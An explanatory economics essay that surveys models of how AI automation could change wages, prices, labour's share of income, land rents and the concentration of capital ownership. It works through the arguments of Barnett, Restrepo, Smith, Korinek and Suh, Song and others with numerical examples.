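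Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because their employment halves while the price hardly changes. When the machine becomes far cheaper, labour's share rises from 50% to 91%, employment nearly recovers, and workers' pay buys 65% more than before automation. Labour's share approaches its original level but never exceeds it.

Jones expects AI to be much cheaper than people at any task it can do, because computers are fast and electricity costs less than wages. But AI may cost more than Jones expects, because the opportunity cost of compute can be far higher than the cost of the electricity.

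The recovery also requires buyers to want many more units at the lower price. If they kept buying 1,000, employment would stay at 1,000 hours, and displaced workers would depend on what buyers did with the $18 they saved on each unit.

People who work at a bottleneck do not always earn more, either. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish between automating an occupation's simple tasks and automating its expert ones. If software takes over an accountant's data entry, the remaining work is harder, fewer people can do it, and pay tends to rise. If it takes over the difficult judgements instead, many more people qualify for the job and pay tends to fall, even though the office has become more productive.

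The speed of change matters too. In 1830, after threshing machines had removed an important source of winter work, English farm labourers rioted, destroying equipment and burning buildings. Jones notes that areas with other jobs had few or no riots.

The fall in labour's share of income is a difficulty for Jones's argument. He writes that workers still receive about two thirds of American national income, but the official measure has fallen to a record low of little more than half. If cheap computing had simply moved spending towards human bottlenecks, the share should have risen. Instead it fell during decades of cheaper computers, though market power or other causes may have outweighed the bottleneck effect.

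### Rising wages with a falling labour share

Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* presents a model in which wages can rise while labour's share falls, as long as the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect. Yango calculates that a 10% increase in AI capital raises output per hour by 1.38% and lowers the labour share by 1.03% of its previous level, so wages rise by the difference, 0.35%.

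The formula behind these figures is

% change in wage for 1% more AI capital = (1 − α) × s − ρ × s

The productivity effect is (1 − α) × s, and the displacement effect is ρ × s. Here α is ordinary physical capital's share of income, 0.33, and s is AI's share of the combined contribution of AI and labour, 0.206. The value of ρ is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI. Yango sets σ at 2, so ρ is 0.5.

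This formula gives the model's two thresholds. Labour's share falls when σ is above 1, but wages fall only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3. If σ were 5 and the other values stayed the same, the displacement effect would be 1.65% and a 10% increase in AI capital would lower wages by about 0.27%.

Yango considers values above 3 implausible because most estimates for labour and capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even high ones reach only about 1.3. But he acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. A system that can do most of an office job may replace a worker much more readily than older machines did, in which case past estimates are too low. On the other hand, the calculation holds physical capital fixed. If investors add buildings, vehicles and tools for people to work with, wages will be higher than the formula implies.

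In the eleven other countries that Autor and Kausik examine, the labour share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that the rise made wage growth about 6% smaller.

### When the gains go elsewhere

Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why new technology would raise interest rates permanently. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, supply one. In the textbook model, savers provide any amount of capital at the same long-run return. Moll and colleagues assume instead that families sometimes lose or spend their fortunes and have to start again. Savers then provide more capital only if it earns more, and the long-run return is

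return = ρ + p × s × capital's share of net income

In this formula, ρ measures how impatient people are, p is the chance each year that a family's fortune disappears, and s measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Automation increases capital's share and therefore the return. If p is 4% and s is 2, a rise in capital's share from 20% to 30% adds 0.8 percentage points to the return.

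That could cancel the workers' gain. Moll and colleagues calculate that the automation of routine jobs between 1980 and 2014 raised productivity by only 2.4%. If output is 100 and capital is 300, raising the return by 0.8 percentage points would give that entire gain to owners of capital. In their model, real wages fall for workers in the lower and middle parts of the pay scale.

They also estimate that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since the 1980s, even though interest on safe assets has fallen. Their simulation probably overstates automation's effect on wages, because they attribute the whole decline in the labour share to automation, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that assumption.

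AI investment is now large enough to affect the cost of capital. Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank called it one of the key factors pushing that cost up, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting from the International Monetary Fund's October meetings. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), data centres also push American rates up, though weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now. The investment boom may pass, so these reports do not establish that the rise is permanent.

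Bottlenecks raise pay most when capital is plentiful. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the highest possible wage is

A × (1 − Φ)^(1/(σ − 1))

where A is the general level of technology, Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, so that tasks depend heavily on one another, automating half of them raises the highest possible wage to four times A. Workers approach that wage only as capital becomes so abundant that its return falls towards zero. If capital is too scarce to take over all the tasks that machines could do, a worker earns just A, the same as a unit of capital.

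Sellers can also keep the gain by raising their mark-ups, the amounts they add to cost when they set a price. In the economy whose output rose from 100 to 120, a new profit of 25 for firms with market power would leave wages at 65, below the original 70. Caselli and Manning point out that an existing mark-up does not cause such a fall in wages if it stays the same.

The gain may go instead to a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot expand. Labour is the main one in Caselli and Manning's argument, which is why workers benefit, but land or a rare mineral needed for robots could take its place. Take an economy in which

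output = √(workers + robots)

With 100 workers and no robots, output is 10. If investors add 300 robots, each as productive as a worker, output doubles to 20, but an extra worker adds half as much as before, so the wage halves. The owner of the fixed factor receives half of output in both cases, so their income doubles from 5 to 10.

Workers gain from better technology because investors can add machines but not people, so labour stays scarce. Full automation, in which machines can do every paid task that people do, would end that scarcity. Caselli and Manning conclude that wages would then fall to zero in the long run and that, with perfect competition, all prices would too.

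The real wage is the wage divided by the price level, so it is undefined if both fall to zero. Caselli and Manning describe this case as an economy of total abundance, and concede that their method is poorly suited to studying the transition to it. During that transition, an hour of work buys more only if prices fall faster than pay.

Jones thinks full automation is far off, but he also thinks living standards could rise if it came. In his example, a shoemaker who competes with machines earns less for each pair, but the things the shoemaker buys are cheaper too, so an hour of work may buy as much as before or more. The owners of the machines would receive nearly all the income, and he regards that inequality as the greater danger. The example assumes that the shoemaker can still make as many shoes in an hour. That requires leather, tools and somewhere to work, and the shoemaker would have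 to bid against the owners of the machines for them.

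## The case that wages can fall faster than prices

A shoemaker who has to outbid the owners of machines for leather and floor space can become poorer even as shoes get cheaper. In January 2025, Barnett used this kind of competition to make a general argument about wages. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. He guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125.

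Barnett's forecast is only about wages. He thinks people could live comfortably on dividends, government payments or charity even if an hour of work no longer bought a meal, and he is broadly optimistic that they will. But people who can't live on their wages depend entirely on that other income, and he doesn't rule out them losing it through expropriation or revolution.

### Ten times the workers on the same land

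Barnett's model describes an economy's output as

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

where Y is output, A productivity, L labour, K capital and W land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. Investors can add capital and AI workers, but they can't add land, and doubling only labour and capital less than doubles output.

Because AGI can do any job, Barnett counts it as labour. L is then the hours that people work plus the equivalent hours of AI work. The wage is labour's marginal product, and the rent of land is the marginal product of land:

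wage = a × Y / L

land rent = c × Y / W

Barnett gives no values for the exponents. Suppose that a is 0.6, that b and c are 0.2 each, and that labour and capital both grow tenfold while people work as many hours as before. Output rises by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3. Since there is ten times as much labour, output per hour of labour falls by 37%, and so does the wage.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
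| Output | 100 | 631 |
| Pay of human workers | 60 | 38 |
| Income from AI workers | 0 | 341 |
| Income from other capital | 20 | 126 |
| Land rent | 20 | 126 |
| Goods that an hour of work buys | 1 | 0.63 |
| Land that an hour of work rents | 1 | 0.10 |

The economy produces more than six times as much as before, yet its human workers earn less in total. Land rent rises 6.3-fold, so an hour of work rents only a tenth as much land.

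The 37% is a fall in the real wage. If automation also halved the price of goods, the money wage would fall by 68%.

A household would lose more than 37%, because it needs land to live on as well as goods. For example, a worker might earn $4,800 a month (160 hours at $30 an hour) and need a basket that costs $3,000, including $400 for the land under the home. If other prices stay the same, monthly pay falls to about $3,030, while more expensive land raises the cost of the basket to about $5,120. The worker's pay then buys about 0.6 baskets, down from 1.6.

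Better technology can offset the fall in the wage. Productivity would have to rise by about 58% to keep an hour's pay worth the same amount of goods. Output would then be ten times higher than at the start, but so would land rent, and an hour of work would still rent only a tenth as much land. Dividing the wage by the rent shows why:

wage / land rent = (a / c) × (W / L)

In this model, how much land an hour of work buys depends only on how much labour there is per plot, not on productivity.

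How far the wage falls depends heavily on the exponent for land. At 0.2, labour and capital have to grow 32-fold to halve the wage. At 0.1, they have to grow about 1,000-fold, and the tenfold increase lowers the wage by only 21%. But AI workers could multiply much faster than people ever have. If labour and capital doubled every year, productivity would have to grow by 15% a year to hold the wage steady with an exponent of 0.2, or by 7% with an exponent of 0.1.

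### When the fall would come

Wages could fall sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the equipment they use. Barnett points out that doubling the American rail network would take extensive planning and slow permitting, while the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. In the example, if labour grows tenfold and capital doesn't grow, the wage falls by 60%. It then partly recovers as investors build more factories and roads.

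On the other hand, wages might rise for many years after AGI arrives. AI systems that do research could speed up innovation, and after the Industrial Revolution innovation raised wages even as the population grew. Barnett finds this plausible in the short run but doubts it can last. Even 1% productivity growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

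He expects population growth to push wages down again once innovation slows, much as in Ricardo's account, except that most of the new workers will be AI systems. In farming societies, pay could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the shortage of workers pushed it back up. AI workers don't need food, so if running one costs less than keeping a person alive, wages can stay below subsistence indefinitely.

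The argument about physical limits is strong over thousands of years but is little help in predicting the next twenty. Barnett instead bases his 1 in 3 estimate for 2045 on his judgement of whether innovation will outpace the spread of AI workers.

Wages could also collapse before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that reaches full automation in 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse to what a unit of capital earns, because the remaining human tasks can't absorb all the displaced workers. The paper's starting values imply a wage about 64% below its initial level, even though the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

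Investment can reverse such a collapse if some tasks still can't be automated. In another of their simulations, a burst of automation pushes wages down, but capital accumulates until labour is scarce again, and wages start to recover around the ninth year.

A fixed factor, such as land or minerals, makes it much harder for wages to recover. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages rise forever when machines take over a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. When they add a fixed factor that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. The fixed factor lowers the return on further investment, so capital eventually stops growing while automation continues. They find that automating research could raise wages, as could reserving enough jobs,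 such as those of judges and priests, for people.

### What it would cost to replace a worker with compute

Full automation need not make wages fall towards zero. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which enough compute can do any job, and compute keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or feeding people, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, which does not. Since the number of people is fixed, firms eventually use compute for every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too.

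At that point, hiring a person saves the compute that would otherwise do the same work, so

wage = compute needed to do the worker's job × what a unit of compute can earn elsewhere

Suppose doing an hour of a nurse's work would take 50 units of compute, and each unit could produce $1 of output elsewhere. The nurse then earns $50 an hour. A clerk whose hour of work would take 8 units earns $8. If the clerk can also do work that would take a machine 12 units an hour, switching raises the clerk's wage to $12, so in the long run people specialise in whatever they can do that would use the most compute. People who keep supplementary jobs earn less than this calculation gives, because at any higher wage firms would automate those jobs too.

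In Restrepo's model, the economy keeps growing after wages stop rising. If human work is worth 100 units of compute and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. When machines supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1%, even if their pay hasn't changed. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income tends to zero.

He uses rough figures to show how far it could fall. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers can perform about 10^21. By that measure, humanity still has many thousands of times the computing capacity of its machines. But he cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible.

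Restrepo nonetheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a group at least that much to stay outside the zone. This doesn't guarantee any individual's wage, so a surgeon's pay could collapse while a gardener's rises.

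It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone needs land, because its workers would then have to outbid AI companies for it. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI could expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, as they do in the example based on Barnett's model, where pay falls from 60 to 38 but land rent rises from 20 to 126. A worker who owns land may come out ahead, while a tenant earns less and pays more rent.

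How fast wages change depends on what holds automation back. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the compute, wages move gradually and workers have time to change jobs. If firms have plenty of compute but are waiting for better algorithms, pay can drop suddenly. A worker with a rare skill might earn $60 an hour until the day an AI system can do the same work with $8 of compute. Workers whose jobs cannot yet be automated can earn unusually high pay in the meantime. Fortune (2026) compares this to the premiums that electricians and plumbers now earn on data-centre projects, though an ordinary construction boom would also raise their pay.

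In two other models, human work can keep more of its value. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops the assumption that compute grows forever. Some physical tasks that people find easy take machines a lot of computation. If replacing everyone who does one essential task would take more compute than the world will ever have, people keep at least part of that work, though this is a demanding condition for a single task to meet. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income can survive as the last human tasks disappear if better tools or more capital make the remaining work valuable enough to compensate.

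### Teams that are worth more than their members

Restrepo values each worker by the compute it would take to replace their work. But *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses a small economic model to show that a team can produce more than its members' abilities suggest. In the model, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Firms need both skills, and the weaker one limits output.

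Six coders working together earn 1.49 each, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI agent. When six writers join the economy, the twelve specialists form two mixed firms and earn 4.13 each, although nobody has become more skilled. A coordinator who helps others work together earns 2.41, despite being poor at both tasks and someone who would come last on a test of individual ability.

Every copy of an AI model has the same strengths and weaknesses, so a team of people with different skills can outperform an AI that is better than the average person. Imas and colleagues also cite OpenAI researchers who ran thousands of AI agents on open mathematical problems and found it hard to get them to divide the work productively.

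This protection could disappear quickly. Employers pay a scarcity rent for people's skills because those skills are in limited supply. Anyone can copy an AI's skills for the price of the compute, so a person whom AI can fully replace no longer receives that rent. In the model, someone who leaves production gets 0.25, a sixth of what even the coders working without writers earned. If AI agents learn to coordinate so well that larger teams always produce more per member, all-AI firms can suddenly displace human firms. Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as scenarios, not forecasts.

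### A job is not the same as a living wage

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but thinks people could still have plentiful, well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. Under this principle, a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if another could do it better.

In his example, a gigaflop of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, the total is $2,200, compared with $1,000 if the compute is used for the appointment. The doctor therefore keeps the job, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much.

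Smith argues that making AI more abundant would not change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for compute, which would raise its opportunity cost. He suggests that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

But the human doctor is safe only as long as that gigaflop can earn $2,000 elsewhere. Suppose data centres can supply more compute for $50 a gigaflop. Firms then add compute until the least valuable use of it earns only $50, and competition brings the price of an AI appointment down to about $50. If five human appointments do as much good as one AI appointment, the human doctor can charge at most $10. The general rule is

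highest wage = cost of an hour of AI / how many times more the AI gets done in that hour

The cost here includes the opportunity cost of the compute, so this is Restrepo's result in another form. At $2,000 the limit is $400, so AI doesn't hold down the pay of a doctor whose appointment is worth $200. At $50 it limits that pay to $10, a twentieth of what the appointment used to be worth.

When Smith reposted his March 2024 Noahpinion essay two years later, he clarified that he had called good jobs possible however capable AI became, not guaranteed, as many readers had thought. He had argued that comparative advantage secures those jobs if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. A chip shortage would do that, because people don't need chips to live, but an energy shortage wouldn't, because people need energy too.

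Barnett objects that comparative advantage determines who does which job, not whether the job pays enough to live on. People can always find work if they will accept a low enough wage. The doctor who charges $10 an appointment still has a comparative advantage in medicine, but 160 appointments a month bring in $1,600, a little over half the price of a $3,000 basket. After Smith's clarification, he and Barnett largely agree on the principle, but they still dispute whether compute will stay expensive.

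### Is AI a worker or a tool?

Barnett's result depends on treating AI as labour. One critic asks why it shouldn't count as capital, as earlier machines did. Counting AI as capital reverses the result, and the wage in the formula rises by 58% if capital grows tenfold while labour and land stay the same.

One objection is that power looms replaced weavers, yet wages rose over the industrial age, partly because most machines still needed operators. AI could also raise wages if people use it as a tool.

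In this model, a machine acts as capital if it still needs people to run it, and as labour if it doesn't. More looms make weavers more valuable because looms produce nothing without them, but more AI systems that can run a factory by themselves do not make its staff more valuable.

The critic expects AI to reach that stage gradually. Call centres may soon stop employing people, but doctors should keep their jobs much longer because mistakes are dangerous, the law requires a licence and patients like to deal with a person. Meanwhile, workers could move into management. A programmer would lead a team of AI programmers, and many more people would start companies because they could staff them cheaply. People might also choose to work fewer hours. Once AI can run the companies too, people would act as a board of directors for the economy and live on what they own.

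That last stage is close to what Barnett hopes for, since he also expects people to live on income other than wages. It does not show that wages would stay high. The gradual path is a stronger objection to his date of 2045, but it does not guarantee high wages either. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do.

### Two principles with opposite predictions

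Part of this dispute comes from within economics. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes (2025) compares two principles, each supported by a long historical record.

One argument is that there is no fixed amount of work to do. When a population grows, the newcomers find useful things to do, and labour keeps its value. If the same is true of AI workers, firms will keep finding profitable uses for them, their price will stay high, and people will still earn a good living alongside them.

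The other principle is that manufactured goods get cheaper as production expands, because producers gain experience and build larger factories. AI workers consist of software, chips, electricity and perhaps robots. If manufacturers can keep making more of them for less, AI workers will be cheap, and anyone who competes with them will earn too little to buy food.

Byrnes describes a race between supply and demand for AI workers, in which their price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. Manufacturers profit by building more AI workers when the price is high, and entrepreneurs, some of them AI systems, profit by finding more for them to do when it is low. Byrnes thinks that anyone who takes both of these principles seriously should expect the economy to more than double every year. That conflicts with a third principle, that economies never grow so fast, so at least one of the three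 must be wrong.

His own guess, based on how much computation a human brain does, is that running an AGI will cost well under $0.10 an hour. A person who produced as much as such a system would earn at most $16 for 160 hours of work. Prices would have to fall by 99.5% for that to buy a basket that now costs $3,000. The guess covers compute and electricity but not robots, so physical work might hold its value longer.

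One of Byrnes's readers replied that wages could be high by one measure and low by another. An hour of human work might become almost worthless compared with an hour of compute, while the price of manufactured food fell even faster. People would then live in luxury by today's standards, except in housing, which regulation helps keep expensive. Their wealth would still be insignificant next to that of the owners of capital. The reader thought some demand for human labour would survive because rich owners would pay for human company and entertainment, and because some legal roles require a human.

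### Which input stays scarce

Smith's best evidence that chips will remain the limit is the cost of making them. The price of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making it harder to expand computing. As long as that is true, AI companies can't produce more AI just by outbidding households for food or electricity.

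Barnett also takes seriously the possibility that wages could fall faster than prices. Large farms use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving nearby households short. In late 19th-century India, growing crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, richer buyers far away drew resources from people who needed them. Barnett imagines the same happening with land. If AI companies can use it for computing, they may push up its price until people can't earn enough to buy the food it could have grown.

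Korinek and Suh think chips and the factories that make them are the likely bottleneck in the short term. Investors can build more chip factories, but they can't create more land or more of the minerals that chips require. Smith could therefore be right while chips are scarce, and Barnett right afterwards. A shortage of chips makes human work more valuable without raising the cost of living, whereas a shortage of land or energy lowers what a worker can produce and raises the price of food and shelter.

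## The case that the gain goes to whoever owns machines and land

A fall in prices helps people in proportion to how much they can spend. If everything halves in price, someone with $1,000 a month can buy what used to cost $2,000, someone with $10,000 can buy what used to cost $20,000, and someone with no money gains nothing.

People get money from work, from what they own and from transfers such as pensions, so

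baskets a household can buy = (wages + income from assets + transfers) / price of the basket

Suppose two households each receive $4,000 a month when a basket of goods costs $2,000. One lives on wages alone, while the other earns $2,000 in wages and receives $2,000 in dividends. Automation then cuts wages by 75% and halves the price of the basket. The household without dividends now has $1,000, enough for one basket instead of two. The other has $2,500, enough for two and a half, even though its dividends have not risen.

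Dividends and rents may well rise when employers save on wages. Any savings that don't reach buyers as lower prices can become income for firms with the power to set their prices, owners of scarce compute, or landowners.

### Savings that never reach the buyer

Pass-through is the part of a fall in production cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. When many firms compete, pass-through is nearly complete, because a firm that charges much more than its costs loses its customers. A firm without competitors passes on less of the saving.

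Suppose 200 people would use a service if it were free, and every extra dollar on the price drives ten of them away, so that nobody buys at $20. The most profitable price for a sole supplier is then halfway between $20 and the cost of serving a customer:

price = ($20 + cost) / 2

When each unit costs $10 to make, the firm charges $15. If automation cuts that cost to $2, the firm charges $11. Buyers get $4 of the $8 saving on each unit, and the firm's total profit rises from $250 to $810.

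Buyers may get even less if the firm competes only with human workers. If people charge $20 for a job and a machine can do it at a cost of $2, the machine's sole supplier can charge just under $20. In the earlier bottleneck example, workers did worst when machine work cost almost as much as their own. A supplier with enough pricing power can hold the price of machine work near that level long after the machine has become cheap to run.

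A second supplier with an equally good machine would change this, since each could win customers by undercutting the other. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, expects a few "superstar" firms to capture much of the value early on, because an AI model costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. The same low cost would also let a rival with a similar model charge very little, so the outcome depends on how many firms can build one.

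Stevenson compares the early spread of AI with Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head grew but real wages barely rose. A typical person born around 1760 stopped working before the new technology made people like them better off.

### When compute stays expensive

Owners of compute can charge far more than it costs to run, but only while customers want more than the machines can supply. Song (2026) compares two cases in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*.

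In one model, firms use a fixed stock of chips together with other resources, and better technology lets them produce the same output with less of everything. Customers do not want more output, so firms spend less and less on production, and the chip owners' income shrinks too. In Song's simulation, that income falls from 64 to almost zero.

In the other case, the chips set a hard limit on output, and customers want more than the chips can produce. However little the electricity costs, customers bid against one another for the limited output, and the owners' income rises from 446 to 607.

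Owning a fixed stock of chips doesn't guarantee a lasting income. If engineers get twice as much work out of each chip, the shortage that made the chips valuable may end.

### Why cheap goods do not always raise rents

Landowners might seem certain to gain, since households that spend less on goods can bid more for homes. Song's model shows when this happens.

People in the model want three things: an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. "Everything else" serves as the currency, so its price is 1. The economy has M units of it, which people can consume or use to make the automated good. As technology improves, each unit of the automated good takes less of "everything else" to make.

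Let X be the quantity of the automated good and q its price, and let S be the quantity of the fixed good and p its price. The numbers β and γ measure how much people want the fixed good and everything else. Three steps give the rent:

1. A person who uses s units of the fixed good and z units of everything else gets satisfaction of β log s + γ log z from them. One more unit of money adds β/(ps) if they spend it on the fixed good and γ/z if they spend it on everything else. They gain by moving money from one to the other until these are equal, which happens when ps = (β/γ)z.
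2. Adding this up over everyone gives pS = (β/γ)Z, where Z is the total amount of everything else that people consume.
3. With competition, spending on the automated good, qX, just covers the resources that go into making it. What remains for people to consume is Z = M − qX.

Together these give

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

The left side is the scarcity rent, the income owners of the fixed good receive because others compete for that good. It moves in the opposite direction to total spending on the automated good.

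Suppose M is 100, S is 10 and β equals γ. The table shows what happens when the automated good becomes 90% cheaper, depending on how much more of it people buy.

| | At the start | People buy a little over 3 times as much | People buy 10 times as much | People buy over 13 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the automated good | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quantity bought | 60 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
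| Spending on it | 60 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Left for everything else | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Price of the fixed good | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The same fall in the price of an automated good can double the price of land, halve it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much more of the good people buy. Cheaper food probably raises rents, because people who can eat for a tenth of the cost don't eat ten times as much, and they can spend the difference on housing. Cheaper entertainment or medical research might lower rents, if people want so much more of these that their total spending on them grows. Production would then draw resources away from everything else, and people would have less money left to bid for land.

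In Song's general test, the effect of automation on rents depends on how fast people's appetite for another unit declines as they get more. Rents rise if that appetite declines by more than 1% for each 1% increase in quantity, and fall if it declines by less. In a simulated economy with 10 units of resources per person, a decline of 1.8% raises the price of the fixed good by 7.1, while a decline of 0.6% lowers it by 3.7.

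The model leaves out some reasons for rents to rise. In it, people use land only for their own enjoyment, whereas in Barnett's model firms need land for production and more machines push up its price. It also holds total resources fixed, so it does not cover an economy that grows tenfold. On the other hand, high rents may encourage people to build taller or move elsewhere, which would hold prices down.

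Much of the past gain to owners seems to have come from housing. Rognlie (2016) found that housing accounts for the entire long-term rise in capital's share of income, after depreciation, in large developed countries. Outside housing, the recent rise only reversed an earlier fall. This is consistent with cheaper goods leaving people more money for rent, but limits on building could also explain it.

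### Who gets to use the land

A higher rent is a cost to tenants and an income to owners, so Song also works out how much of the fixed good each person can use. After buying automated goods, people spend a fraction δ = β/(β + γ) of their remaining money, including any rent they receive, on the fixed good. Substituting the price from the identity gives

share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of land owned

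Purchasing power here is what a person has left after buying automated goods, before counting income from land.

Suppose δ is one half. A surgeon has 80% of the purchasing power and owns 20% of the land, while a farmer has 20% of the purchasing power and owns 80% of the land. Each can use half of the land, because the farmer's rents make up for low earnings. If a reform then divides the land equally, the surgeon's share of use rises to 65% and the farmer's falls to 35%. Access becomes unequal because the farmer now has less rent to make up for low earnings.

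If the surgeon had owned 80% of the land as well as having 80% of the purchasing power, the same reform would have reduced the surgeon's share of use from 80% to 65%. The effect of equalising ownership of an asset therefore depends on who has the other sources of income.

Song repeats the exercise with 200 people and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has almost everything. Dividing the land equally raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.117 if the people with the least purchasing power had owned the most land, and lowers it from 0.235 to 0.117 if the people with the most purchasing power had owned the most. High earners usually own more land, although retired homeowners with small pensions are an exception, so spreading land ownership would normally reduce inequality.

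People who own no land have to pay to use it. If falling wages halve their share of total purchasing power, they can afford only half as much land, however cheap automated goods become.

### A richer economy with poorer workers

In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) models an economy in which total consumption rises while the poorest workers consume less. "Incomplete markets" means that people can't insure themselves against their skills losing value, so they have to rely on savings. Automation replaces some low-skill work and makes high-skill work more productive.

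The table shows the more optimistic of Bayraktar's two scenarios. It compares economies that have finished adjusting. "Low-wealth" households are those with savings below a fixed level.

| | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 1.246 | 1.474 |
| Total capital | 2.540 | 4.144 |
| Pay of low-skill, low-wealth households | 0.671 | 0.496 |
| Their consumption | 0.844 | 0.702 |
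| Pay of high-skill, low-wealth households | 1.119 | 2.115 |
| Their consumption | 1.051 | 1.129 |

Total consumption rises by 18%, but consumption by low-skill, low-wealth households, who are about a sixth of the population, falls by 17%. Their pay drops by a quarter, and they have too little capital to offset the loss.

Bayraktar chose the strength of these effects to build scenarios, so the figures are not a forecast. In the pessimistic scenario, automation replaces more low-skill work, makes old equipment obsolete sooner and pushes people out of high-skill jobs. Total consumption then falls by about half.

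In that scenario, ownership appears to have little effect on total consumption, which rises by only 1.5% when the share of automation profits going to domestic asset owners increases from zero to 60%. But this is weak evidence against spreading ownership more widely, because households still receive those profits in proportion to the wealth they already have. Skills matter much more, with total consumption nearly doubling at the same level of automation if automation helps people move into high-skill work instead of pushing them out of it.

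### Who owns shares and homes

The richest 1% of American households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the largest share since records began in 1989, while the poorer half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

Shares in companies are even more concentrated. The poorer half of households owned 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the richest 1% hold more than half of stock wealth. If dividends follow these holdings, the poorer half receive about $1 of every $100 that companies pay to American households, and an average household in the top 1% receives more than 2,000 times as much as an average household in the poorer half.

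Ownership is also uneven within the richest 1%. In the third quarter of 2025, this group held $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds (St. Louis Fed, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), of which the richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion (St. Louis Fed, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%.

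Some of this concentration could disappear if share prices fell. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, and their typical holding was $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). Many more own shares through funds and retirement accounts, but 42% of Americans had no shares of any kind in 2022 (Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century*).

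Homes matter more to poorer households. Trammell and Patel write that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, though about a quarter of all Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

They doubt that an ordinary house will gain much value from automation, because it doesn't help to make chips, robots or energy. Little of its value usually comes from scarce land. The median American house costs about as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, mostly because of the building and its closeness to other people. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of global income, or considerably more if urban land is included.

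But a house is useful to the people who live in it even if it earns no income. If rents rise, homeowners still have somewhere to live, while tenants have to pay the higher rent.

### Living on capital instead of wages

Falling wages need not make people poor if their other income grows. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *Life after work* for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect wages to collapse and most people to become much richer. Machines would produce everything workers used to produce, and firms could multiply that output by adding more machines. The income from that output has to go to someone, and people can receive it as dividends, rent or government payments.

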